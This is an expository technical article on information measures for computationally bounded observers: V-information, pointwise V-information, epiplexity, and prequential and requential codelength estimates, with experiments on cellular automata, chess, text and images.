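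A dataset of hateful and offensive tweets had a similar weakness. BERT could use 0.724 bits of information about the labels from the text, and 50 potentially offensive words alone accounted for 0.490 of them. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) found that offensive words accounted for 0.563 of the 0.649 bits usable by a different model, DistilGPT2. They turned such comparisons into ten standard tests and applied them to collections of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The difference in length alone often helped predict which answer people preferred, so a model trained on these data could learn to favour long answers.

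PVI scores are fairly consistent across models when a dataset has plenty of usable information. On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between models' scores. On CoLA, which has less usable information, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65, so a single sentence's score depends heavily on the choice of model.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used PVI to study how online shops have changed since AI systems began to choose products. They asked GPT-5-mini to select or reject products from more than six million listings on the marketplace Etsy, and trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict its decisions from the text. Listings from before ChatGPT's release had 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision, of a possible 1 bit. Later listings had 0.143 bits more. In a survey, the usable information for human buyers changed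 by −0.015 bits, not distinguishable from zero.

More usable information makes the AI's decisions easier to predict, which could mean easier rejections as well as more sales. Rewording old listings with GPT-5-mini raised usable information by only 0.019 bits, so AI-written prose does not explain the change. The data are observational and do not show whether sellers were trying to influence AI systems.

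### The choice of predictors and the cost of finding them

The set $\mathcal{V}$ restricts a predictor's form rather than its running time. Logistic regression on the raw bits cannot compute exclusive-or, which takes a single operation, but logistic regression on a million inputs is allowed a million multiplications. V-information also does not count the bits needed to describe a predictor, so a family may contain enormous lookup tables without penalty.

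Defining $\mathcal{V}$ as all predictors that run within a time limit would still not account for how hard it is to find one, as with the cipher stream from JAX. If the garrison keeps the same key pair, one fast predictor contains the private key, so the ciphertext has the full 0.47 bits of V-information about the order. If the garrison uses a new key pair for every message, the V-information is close to zero.

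This affects the RSA example that Xu and colleagues used to introduce the measure. They put the V-information of encrypted text at about zero for a class of language-processing functions, which is correct if no function in the class can decrypt it. But a large enough neural network can decrypt RSA with a particular key built into its weights. If the class includes such networks and the key is fixed, the V-information as defined is high, even though training would almost certainly never find those weights and an experiment would give an estimate of zero.

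The expected loss of a trained predictor $q$ separates into three parts:

$$\mathrm{loss}(q) = H(Y \mid X) + [H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X)] + [\mathrm{loss}(q) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)].$$

The first part is uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The first bracket is the loss from being restricted to $\mathcal{V}$, which *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the V-entropy gap. The second bracket is the loss from not having found the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) makes a similar division, because a richer family reduces one loss and better training or calibration reduces the other. For the garrison's fixed key, all 0.47 bits are in the second bracket.

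Experiments measure $\mathrm{loss}(q)$, and Zhang and colleagues, like Frey and Ethayarajh, acknowledge that training may not find the best predictor. Poor training usually makes the estimate too low, because the no-input predictor is easy to fit: it only has to learn how common each label is. Poor training also complicates comparisons over time. The increase on Etsy could mean that the best predictor can now get more information from the listings, or that training finds a good predictor more easily.

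Results for one family of predictors may also reveal little about another. Some methods for fair machine learning transform people's data so that a chosen family cannot recover a sensitive attribute such as gender or age. Xu and colleagues did this for predictors that average the labels of training examples, with weights that depend on distance. A two-layer neural network could still recover the attribute from the transformed data, scoring 0.857 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores information. This is a sensible way to interpret a probing result, but someone who wants to keep an attribute secret has to consider every family an attacker might use.

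High V-information does not show that a system uses the information either. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) compares two systems whose internal states both match a random bit exactly. For any family that contains the right predictor, each state has 1 bit of V-information about the random bit. One system always answers correctly, while the other is wrong half the time because it does not use its state properly. Likewise, a successful probe shows that the probe can read a property from a network's activations, but the network itself may not use that property.

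Andrews and Mengaldo found an example of this in their real datasets. The text contained measurable information about future values, but for most datasets and estimators, text from the wrong date was about as informative as text from the right date. When they added the text to forecasting models, the median error increased on every dataset except the climate one.

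## How does epiplexity divide data into structure and noise?

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues defined epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It counts the bits needed to describe a predictor, which V-information leaves out. Like sophistication, epiplexity is the length of the model in a two-part code, but the model must run within a time limit.

### The definition

Let $X$ be a random variable whose values are $n$-bit strings, and let $T(n)$ be the time limit. A program $P$ counts as a model only if it can do both of these things within $T(n)$ steps:

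- Evaluation: given any string $x$, it outputs a probability $P(x)$.
- Sampling: given a supply of random bits, it outputs a string, and each string $x$ comes up with probability exactly $P(x)$.

The probabilities must add up to 1. Among all such programs, let $P^\star$ be the one with the shortest expected two-part code,

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P}\,\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\},$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the shorter program wins a tie. The epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy of $X$ are the two parts of that code:

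$$S_T(X) = |P^\star|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)].$$

The sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy is at least the Shannon entropy of $X$, because no model's expected log loss can be lower than that. It is at most $n$ plus a constant, because a short program can always treat the data as fair coin tosses. A longer time limit cannot raise the sum, since it allows more programs, but neither part has to fall individually.

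In machine learning, $X$ usually stands for a whole dataset, so the code includes the model once and uses it on every sample. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits to state and saves one bit per sample. The best model leaves the rule out when there are 500 samples and includes it when there are 2,000. Epiplexity therefore tends to grow with the amount of data.

### Coin tosses, alternating bits and a stretched seed

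The table compares four measures, in bits, for three sources of million-bit strings. The alternating source outputs 0101… or 1010… with equal probability, and the generator stretches a random 128-bit seed.

| Source | Shannon entropy | $K^t$ of a typical string | $H_T$ | $S_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | A few dozen |
| Alternating bits | 1 | A few dozen | About 1 | A few dozen |
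| Pseudorandom generator | At most 128 | 128 plus the generator's code | About 1,000,000 | A few dozen |

For coin tosses, every model has an expected log loss of at least a million bits. The uniform model achieves this minimum with a very short program, so a longer program cannot reduce the loss further. For the alternating source, a short program can assign probability 1/2 to each of the two possible strings.

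The generator's output has a large $H_T$ even though a short, fast program prints each string. That program contains the seed, whereas a model in the definition of epiplexity has to assign probabilities to the output of every seed.

One candidate is a model with a particular seed built in. It could give half its probability to that seed's output and spread the other half evenly over all strings. Building in the seed would add about 128 bits to the model, and the data would take one extra bit to encode whenever its seed was different. The encoding would be much shorter when the seed matched, but that happens only once in $2^{128}$ draws, so the average reduction is less than $10^{-32}$ bits.

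Another candidate is the generator itself, run on a random seed. It samples from exactly the right distribution, but it cannot evaluate probabilities within the time limit. If no two seeds give the same output, the correct probability is $2^{-128}$ for a string that some seed produces and zero for any other. Checking a string against every seed would take about ten trillion years at $10^{18}$ seeds a second, and a fast test would break the generator.

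There is a similar gap between printing and predicting for single infinite sequences. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) recounts a proof that, if one-way functions exist, short and fast programs can compress some sequences to a degree that no polynomial-time strategy for betting on the next bit can fully exploit.

The need to evaluate probabilities also excludes the time-limited interpreter, which could serve as the model for almost any string when computation was unlimited. Finzi and colleagues show that replacing $K$ with $K^t$ in the definition of sophistication is not enough to exclude it, and makes every string's sophistication a small constant. As a probability model, this interpreter runs a random program. Sampling from it is easy, but evaluating $P(x)$ means adding up the probabilities of all programs that print $x$. A fast way to do that could be used to distinguish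 pseudorandom strings from random ones, because pseudorandom strings have unusually short, fast programs.

### The theorem on pseudorandom output

Let $G$ stretch a random $k$-bit seed to $n$ bits, and let $\varepsilon(k)$ be the largest advantage that any efficient test has in telling its output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for some constant $c$,

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c, \qquad S_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon(k).$$

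Here $U_k$ is the random seed, and the subscript means that the bounds hold for any polynomial time limit. With a million output bits and an advantage of at most $10^{-12}$, the term $n\varepsilon(k)$ is one millionth of a bit.

The proof turns any good model into a test. The test accepts a string if the model's code for it is at least $t$ bits shorter than $n$, so that $P(x) \ge 2^{-(n-t)}$. Since probabilities sum to 1, at most $2^{n-t}$ strings can meet this threshold, so the test accepts a string of coin tosses with probability at most $2^{-t}$. It can accept the generator's output with probability at most $\varepsilon(k)$ higher than that. Adding up these limits for every $t$ from 1 to $n$ shows that the model saves less than about two bits on average. The whole two-part code is at most $n + c$ bits long, which leaves at most about $c + 2$ bits for describing the model.

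The model in this argument can be nearly $n$ bits long, so the generator has to withstand non-uniform attackers, whose programs can contain a lot of information prepared in advance.

### Data that need a long model

Epiplexity is tiny in all three examples, but Finzi and colleagues proved that it can grow without limit if there exist one-way functions that withstand non-uniform attackers. Under that assumption, there is a sequence of random variables $X_n$ on $n$-bit strings for which $S_{\mathrm{Poly}}(X_n)$ grows at least in proportion to $\log n$.

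The data in the proof are pairs $(x, F_K(x))$, much like the AES pairs that Fortnow described. $F_K$ is a pseudorandom function, so no efficient test without the key $K$ can distinguish its outputs from those of a truly random function. The key is fixed and has $m$ bits, $x$ is a random $m$-bit string, and $F_K(x)$ has slightly more than $4m$ bits. A model that contains the key is about $m$ bits long, and encoding $x$ takes another $m$ bits, for a total of about $2m$. Encoding the pair as coin tosses takes about $5m$ bits.

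A short program can't do nearly as well for most keys. Any one program predicts well for only a negligible fraction of keys, because otherwise it would give a test that breaks $F$. Fewer than $2^{s+1}$ programs have at most $s$ bits. If $2^{s+1}$ times that fraction is less than 1, there is at least one key for which none of these programs predicts well, so the best model for that key must be longer than $s$ bits.

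The guarantee is weak because "negligible" means only that the fraction eventually falls below $1/m^c$ for every $c$, which allows $s$ to be at most of order $\log m$. For a terabyte of data $\log_2 n$ is about 43, while trained networks appear to contain megabytes of structure or more. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is far from the power laws they see in some natural data.

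The same argument gives a better bound under a stronger assumption. If no efficient non-uniform attack on $F$ has an advantage above $2^{-\sqrt{m}}$, then $s$ can be about $\sqrt{m}$. For a million-bit key, that is 1,000 bits instead of 20. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) derives pseudorandom functions with this kind of security from one-way functions that are comparably hard to invert, but only against attackers with no information prepared in advance. The true epiplexity is probably close to $m$, the number of bits in the key, and even this better bound is far below $m$.

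### Deterministic computation

Finzi and colleagues use these definitions to address three apparent paradoxes, in which theorems about unlimited observers seem to conflict with machine learning practice. For example, deterministic computation cannot raise Shannon entropy and can raise Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of the program. Yet AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the rules and a short learning algorithm, without human games, and its network takes megabytes to store.

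The theorem on generators resolves part of this by showing that stretching a 128-bit seed to a million bits raises the time-bounded entropy by at least 999,872 bits, less a small constant. A function that is short and fast in both directions cannot raise it this much. A model can find the probability of an output by undoing the function and evaluating the probability of the input, so the total code grows by little more than the length of the function's program. Finzi and colleagues conclude that people who make synthetic data should choose functions without simple, efficient inverses.

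But the theorem shows only that computation can create noise. A secure pseudorandom generator produces almost no epiplexity, so a function that is hard to invert may add nothing for an observer to learn. Finzi and colleagues rely on examples and experiments for their claim that computation creates structure.

The amount of structure a computation creates also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crashes. A learner who sees only the simulated prices may have to work out how falling prices force further sales. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can drop sharply.

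### The order of the data

By Shannon's measure, the order in which one learns two things does not affect the total:

$$H(X) + H(Y \mid X) = H(Y) + H(X \mid Y).$$

The order of the data can matter a great deal to a bounded observer. If two large primes come before their product, the observer can predict the product with one multiplication, but if the product comes first, predicting the primes requires factoring it, which is much harder.

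Finzi and colleagues define conditional versions of both measures by giving the model one variable as input and scoring its predictions of the other. They then take a one-way permutation $f$, a uniformly random $n$-bit $X$, and $Y = f(X)$. Predicting $X$ and then $Y$ takes about $n$ bits, all of them for $X$. Predicting $Y$ first also takes about $n$ bits, but predicting $X$ from $Y$ then takes more than $c\log n$ additional bits, for every constant $c$ and large enough $n$.

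The proof uses the sampling requirement. A model that can sample $X$ given $Y$ can be used to attack $f$, and its chance of success is the average probability it assigns to the correct $X$. If no efficient attack succeeds with probability above $2^{-60}$, that average is at most $2^{-60}$, so the expected log loss is at least 60 bits. Without the sampling requirement, the gap would disappear through the loophole described for V-information, since a program can check a proposed $x$ without being able to find it.

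It follows that some efficient models must violate Bayes' theorem, which requires the joint probability of the pair to be the same in either order. Suppose an efficient model can predict the pair in both orders and is accurate when $X$ comes first. For some $x$, the joint probability it computes with $X$ first is larger than the one it computes in the reverse order, by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

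This theorem is also about noise. If $f(x)$ looks unrelated to $x$, the reverse order has less structure than the forward order, because the forward model must contain a program for $f$, while the best reverse model just guesses. Finzi and colleagues' evidence that a network can learn more from a harder order comes from experiments with chess games.

### Models richer than the process

Finzi and colleagues argue that, for computationally bounded observers, a model trained on data can learn things that the process that generated the data does not contain, because producing data and predicting them can require different programs. People often infer the opposite from the fact that no model can have a lower expected log loss than the generating process.

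The epiplexity paper borrows an illustration from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and then write the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit must reason from the clues. More simply, a process might pick a coin's bias at random and print the results of 1,000 tosses. A good predictor of the next toss estimates the bias from the tosses so far, which the process itself never does.

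In the general version, a program draws a random string $Z$, prints all but $h$ of its bits, and then prints $f(Z)$. A model can predict $f(Z)$ by trying all $2^h$ settings of the hidden bits and discarding those that conflict with what it has already seen. This takes 1,024 runs of $f$ with 10 hidden bits, but is infeasible with 100. A bounded model then needs a more efficient method of inference, if one exists, and the program that produced the data might not contain that method.

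Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no general limit on this extra structure. More precisely, they think that no constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ guarantee

$$S_{T_2}(G(U_k)) \le |G| + c_1$$

for every program $G$ that runs in time $T_1$ and every time limit $T_2$ greater than $T_1 + c_2$. They have not proved it.

The inequality does hold when a model has enough time to try every seed. The model can run $G$ on all $2^k$ seeds and count how many produce each string, which gives the exact probabilities. This model is only a constant longer than $G$, and its loss equals the Shannon entropy. No model has a lower loss, so the best model cannot be longer than this one. Any structure beyond the length of the generating program must therefore come from the limit on computation.

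Emergence is another possible source of such structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule updates every cell of a grid, and patterns such as gliders form, move and collide. An observer with enough time can predict the grid $k$ steps ahead exactly by applying the rule $k$ times. An observer with less time can still do better than guessing by learning the patterns and how they interact, but this takes a longer program than applying the rule does.

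Finzi and colleagues call a rule $\Phi$ epiplexity-emergent if it meets two conditions for some pair of time limits, with $T_1$ growing more slowly than $T_2$. For a single step, the difference

$$S_{T_1}(\Phi(X) \mid X) - S_{T_2}(\Phi(X) \mid X)$$

must stay bounded as the grid grows. For some number of steps $k$, which may depend on the size of the grid, the same difference for $\Phi^k$ must grow without limit. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the patterns.

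Mathematics may behave the same way. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems accepted by Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A short program with unlimited time can find them by checking every possible string. If time is limited, the best model would probably be longer, because it would have to store the parts of mathematics that come up most often.

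### How stable is the division?

These examples imply that epiplexity can rise and then fall as the time limit grows. Suppose there are only three serious candidates for predicting a million cells of the Game of Life many steps ahead:

| Model | Running time | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | A millisecond | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| A catalogue of patterns | A second | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 |
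| Exact simulation | An hour | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

As the time limit increases from a millisecond to an hour, the total only falls, but epiplexity rises from 100 bits to 50,000 and then drops to 1,000, so an epiplexity figure has no meaning without its time limit. In a realistic case such as chess, a short program that searches every line of play to the end would play perfectly, but it would need so much computation that a network with millions of parameters is the better model for any real observer. Finzi and colleagues expect that for natural data, at realistic budgets, more computation usually reveals more structure.

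The choice of programming language can matter just as much. For example, $X$ might be one particular sequence of a million coin tosses, fixed in advance, so that it has only one possible value. The uniform model is a few dozen bits long, and encoding the data with it takes another million bits. A model that contains the whole sequence is about a million bits long, and the data then takes no additional bits. The two totals differ by a small constant, and the language determines which is smaller, so the epiplexity of this sequence is either a few dozen bits or about a million.

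Averaging over random sequences removes this example but not the underlying problem. The 1,000-bit rule that saves one bit per sample enters the best model at about 1,000 samples. At that point, one more sample can raise the epiplexity by 1,000 bits while the total hardly changes. As with sophistication, one remedy is to report the whole curve, which here shows how the loss falls as the permitted model length grows.

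### The cost of finding the model

The definition of epiplexity limits the time to run $P^\star$ but not the time to find it, so it does not quite support Finzi and colleagues' description of epiplexity as the structure that a bounded observer can extract from data. The pairs $(x, F_K(x))$ from their existence theorem are an example. The best model's total is at most about $2m$ bits, so it must predict $F_K(x)$ far better than chance. An efficient learner that could find such a model from examples would break the pseudorandom function. The theorem's proof that the best model is long therefore relies on structure that no bounded learner can extract.

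*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) calls epiplexity a "static, in-principle quantity" that does not depend on how learning happens. It treats this as a difference in scope rather than a mistake, and studies what learning irreversibly uses up. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that, for methods that learn only from the score of each program they try, the amount of search needed in the worst case grows, under certain conditions, at least exponentially with the length of the shortest program. Methods that infer structure more directly can be faster, but they miss some programs.

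Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use "epiplexity" for a second quantity, which depends on what a learner has stored. It is the mutual information between the learner's internal state and a variable that describes its environment. They do not assume that it equals the epiplexity of Finzi and colleagues, which they recommend as a practical companion when the environment variable is unavailable. But mutual information brings back the problem with encryption. A learner that merely copies two blocks of the JAX cipher stream into memory has nearly 256 bits of information about the key and cannot use any of it.

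Finzi and colleagues criticize V-information for ignoring the time needed to find a predictor, and say that their own approach places a single time limit on training and use. Their estimates of epiplexity do this because the program rebuilds a network by replaying a training run, so the time for that run counts toward the limit, although the time spent on trial runs to choose the settings does not. But the definition also allows programs that no training run would produce. In a footnote, they mention allowing only models that a given training method can reach with a given network design. That would exclude the cipher's key, but the result would then depend on the training method as well as the data.

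## What do codelength measurements on neural networks show?

Computing epiplexity exactly would mean searching every program that runs within the time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search only neural networks. They then need to know how short a description of a trained network can be. Writing out the weights gives a poor answer, because a network with 100 million weights takes 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits per weight whether it trained on a whole library or a single page. A program that repeats the training run can be much shorter.

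### Prequential coding

Prequential coding turns a training run into a message. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training algorithm. They then repeat three steps for each token of the data:

1. The sender encodes the token using the network's current predictions, which takes as many bits as the network's log loss on that token.
2. The receiver decodes the token using an identical copy of the network.
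3. Both train their copies on the token, so the copies stay identical.

At the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. The length of the message is the sum of the losses, which is the area under the training loss curve. Here is a small example with 8,000 tokens:

| Tokens | Average loss (bits) | Bits sent | Bits above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 5.0 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
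| 1,001–2,000 | 4.0 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 3.5 | 3,500 | 500 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 3.2 | 3,200 | 200 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 3.1 | 3,100 | 100 |
| 5,001–8,000 | 3.0 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 27,800 | 3,800 |

The finished network could encode the same data in 24,000 bits. The full message takes 27,800 bits and delivers the network as well, so the remaining 3,800 bits are an estimate of what the network absorbed. In general, if $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on token $z_i$ and $P_M$ is the final network, the estimate is

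$$|P| \approx \sum_{i} \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(z_i)}\right),$$

the area between the loss curve and its final level. For coin tosses the loss never falls, and for a simple repeating pattern it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases. A large area requires a long, substantial fall.

The 3,800 bits are the difference between two totals, not the length of an actual code for the network. Each total is an upper bound on the length of a shortest description, but the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on anything. Even if a 3,800-bit program for the network exists, it might take far too long to run, because the rule that justifies the subtraction fails under time limits.

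In practice the estimate tends to be too high, because at every token it counts the whole gap between the network's current predictions and its final ones, although the network can learn only a little from one token. Slower learning also raises the estimate. If each stage in the table had lasted twice as long, the final loss would be the same but the estimate would be 7,600 bits. Finzi and colleagues limit this problem by tuning the network's size and training settings to make the total code short.

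### Other measures from the same curve

Several other measures start from the same sum of losses and differ in what they subtract from it. Suppose the curve above came from a network learning to predict 8,000 labels, whose true entropy given the input is 2.9 bits each:

| Measure | Bits subtracted | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length in probing | None | 27,800 | How hard is it to learn this property from these features? |
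| Surplus description length | 23,200, the labels' entropy | 4,600 | How much does it cost to learn this task, beyond its unavoidable uncertainty? |
| Excess description length | 24,000, the loss of the final network | 3,800 | How much did this training run add to the model? |

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed description-length probing in 2020 to study properties such as parts of speech in a network's activations. A large enough probe may learn even arbitrary labels, so its final accuracy can be misleading. If the probe needs many examples to reach that accuracy, the total codelength will be large.

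The total codelength keeps growing with every new example, even after the network has stopped improving. Surplus description length subtracts the entropy of the labels, so it stops growing once the loss reaches that entropy. Finzi and colleagues explain that Whitney and colleagues, who introduced the measure in 2020, use it to compare pretrained representations and prefer small values, because a good representation makes a new task easy to learn. The true entropy is usually unknown, so Whitney and colleagues can subtract a fixed target loss instead.

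Researchers can use excess description length to investigate whether fine-tuning taught a model something new or only brought out what it could already do. It uses the same subtraction as the prequential estimate of epiplexity, but it describes one training run of one model. Epiplexity is meant to describe the data, so its estimate has to come from the best network for a given compute budget.

### Requential coding

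Most of the 27,800 bits in the example specify exactly which tokens the network trained on. The network would have learned much the same things if it had trained on another sample from the same source. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) use this freedom in the choice of sample to describe a network in far fewer bits.

The method uses two networks. The student is the network that the code describes, and the teacher is usually a similar network training on real data. The sender and receiver each have a copy of the student. At each step, the student generates a list of candidates for its next training batch, using a pseudorandom generator whose seed both sides share. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution, and transmits only the candidate's position in the list. The receiver generates the same candidate,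 and both copies of the student train on it.

If student and teacher agree completely, the first candidate will do. If the student considers eight outcomes equally likely and the teacher is certain of one of them, the right one turns up after about eight tries, and its position takes about three bits to state. On average, the position takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution $Q_t$ from the student's distribution $P_t$. The whole code therefore has a length of about

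$$\sum_{t} D(Q_t\,\|\,P_t).$$

The overhead is at most a few bits plus a logarithmic term per batch, which is negligible for batches of 100,000 tokens or more. When the teacher predicts well, the divergence is close to the difference between the two networks' losses on real data. Suppose the student follows the loss curve in the table, and the teacher's loss is lower by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits per token in the first five stages and equal to the student's after that. The requential code then takes about 1,100 bits, while the prequential estimate is 3,800.

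Reconstructing the student from this code takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Producing the code is usually infeasible, because the sender would have to examine about $2^{D(Q_t\|P_t)}$ candidates for each batch. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length without producing the code, by sampling batches directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

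The code length is an upper bound on the length of the student's shortest description, but it can be much longer than that description. It never decreases during training, so it includes information that the student later forgets. It also depends on the teacher. Averaging the teacher's recent weights shortened the code, as did periodically resetting the teacher to the student and retraining it to its previous loss.

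Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. The full prequential code was longer than a list of the network's weights at 32 bits each, and even the area between the loss curve and the final loss was much larger than the requential code length.

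They also found that larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, across sizes spanning about two orders of magnitude. Some of the bits for a small network must therefore reflect how inefficiently it learns rather than structure in the data. But the comparison did not hold computation fixed. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the extra computation larger networks use, and think more computation could also shorten the codes for small networks.

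To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train networks of many sizes and keep the one with the shortest total code for each computing budget. Across four groups of datasets, the prequential estimates were typically several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods produced similar rankings of the datasets, especially within a group. They recommend the prequential method for rough rankings and the requential method for accuracy.

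With requential coding, the total codelength of the network and the data is an upper bound on epiplexity plus time-bounded entropy, apart from sampling error. The network's codelength alone is not an upper bound on epiplexity, because the best program might be longer and predict better. For example, a network's loss on pairs of blocks encrypted with a fixed secret key would never fall, so the epiplexity estimate would be about zero and would leave out the key.

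### Cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbors, which allows 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the row at the start, for three rules:

| Rule | Behavior | Training loss | Estimated entropy | Estimated epiplexity |
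|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Fell quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Did not fall | Maximal | About zero |
| 54 | Complex, with moving patterns | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The rules are equally short and take the same time to run, so the experiment shows that similar programs can produce very different data for a transformer to learn. It does not measure epiplexity as defined, because a short program can apply any of these rules 48 times and predict the final row without error. The estimates are for 100 million tokens, or about 1.6 million rows, which take about 5 billion cell updates to simulate. Just running a million-parameter network on that many tokens takes 200 trillion operations. At such budgets, all three rules have tiny epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues expect a fixed architecture to cause only minor errors in most cases,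 but here it changes the result completely.

A second experiment with rule 54 let some networks use this simpler solution. One kind of network predicted the row after 64 steps directly. The other, called looped, also predicted intermediate rows, four steps apart, and used each one to predict the next. The code for the looped network had to include the intermediate rows. At small compute budgets, the direct network had the shorter total code, and its estimated epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the looped network had the shorter one, and both the total code length and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply.

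The definition predicts this rise and fall when a short, slow program replaces a long, fast one. But the researchers chose the intermediate rows themselves. Versions with rows 8, 16 or 32 steps apart did no better than the direct network, so the budget at which the drop occurs depends on the form of the prediction task as well as on the data.

Finzi and colleagues also tested rule 30 in reverse. A transformer that predicted a row from the row eight steps earlier reached the lowest possible loss, while one that had to recover the earlier row did not. They regard rule 30 as probably one-way, but inverting only eight steps does not become hard as the row gets longer. Each final cell depends on only 17 starting cells, so a standard dynamic-programming algorithm can recover all possible starting rows one cell at a time, with work per cell that does not grow with the row's length. The difference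 in loss between the two directions is therefore again partly due to the limits of transformers.

Two other experiments give better evidence that a network can learn methods that the program generating its data does not use. In the first, a program applied rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells, and the network was given the starting row with up to five cells hidden. Its loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, the lowest possible. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the network were testing every possibility, and the estimated epiplexity also rose.

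The second program wrote out a table of the probabilities with which each of eight symbols follows another, hid the entries for some symbols, and then printed a random sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. A network only has to read the table if every entry is visible, but if every entry is hidden, it has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence so far, which the generating program never does. When only some entries were hidden, the network's final loss matched the best possible result from doing both, and its estimated epiplexity was higher than when all or none were hidden.

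### Chess, text and images

Finzi and colleagues used chess games to test whether the order of the data matters. They prepared two versions of a dataset of online games, one with each game's moves before its final position and one with the moves after it. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward, while predicting the moves from the position requires inferring how the game reached it. They trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion characters of each version.

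At small compute budgets, the two orders gave similar results. With more computation, the position-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher estimated epiplexity, meaning that its final loss was worse but the network learned more bits in reaching it.

They then compared chess with web text and small images, at a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations for 5 billion tokens of each. Text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess and then images, although the images contained the most total information. More than 99% of the information in the images counted as random, mostly the exact brightness of each pixel.

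For larger datasets, they combined prequential coding with published scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many networks. In these formulas, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens $D$ is $(D_0/D)^\beta$, where $D_0$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. With unlimited computation, the estimated epiplexity of a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens approaches

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}.$$

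The constants used by Finzi and colleagues give the following results for a trillion tokens, converted to bits:

| Data | $\beta$ | $D_0$ | Estimated epiplexity in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1.49 billion | 90 billion bits |
| 32 × 32 images, one token per pixel value | 0.399 | 1.95 million | 5 billion bits |
| 32 × 32 grids of learned image codes | 0.560 | 163 million | 14 billion bits |

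The figure for text is about 11 gigabytes, or 3% of the total code. The figure for images nearly triples when learned codes replace raw pixels, so it depends heavily on how the data is prepared. A trillion text tokens and a trillion image tokens are also not equivalent amounts of data. The large gap between text and images supports the ranking, but none of these numbers is a fixed property of text or images.

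Qiu and colleagues obtained the same ranking with requential coding. They trained networks on 5 billion tokens each of text, images, random strings and repeating strings, using each token only once because a network that trains repeatedly on the same data also learns its accidental details. The code for the network was longest for text, shorter for images and very short for the two artificial sources. The full prequential code was similar in length for text, images and random strings, because it also encodes the randomness in the data.

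### Performance on new tasks

A short code for a network limits how far its expected loss on new data from the same source can exceed its training loss. For a 247-million-parameter network trained on web text, Qiu and colleagues proved that the expected loss of a slightly smoothed version exceeds its training loss by at most 0.26 nats (about 0.38 bits) per token, with 99% confidence. No comparable theorem covers new kinds of task. For those, the hope is that training on data with high epiplexity makes a network learn more methods, some of which it can reuse.

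Finzi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the chess networks on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. On difficult chess puzzles, the two networks were about equally accurate. The network that had trained with the position first was significantly better at judging which side had the advantage in a given position. Higher epiplexity might explain this, but so might the input format, since this task presents a position and only that network had already learned to use a position as its input. The puzzles present a sequence of moves, which may be why that network did no better on them.

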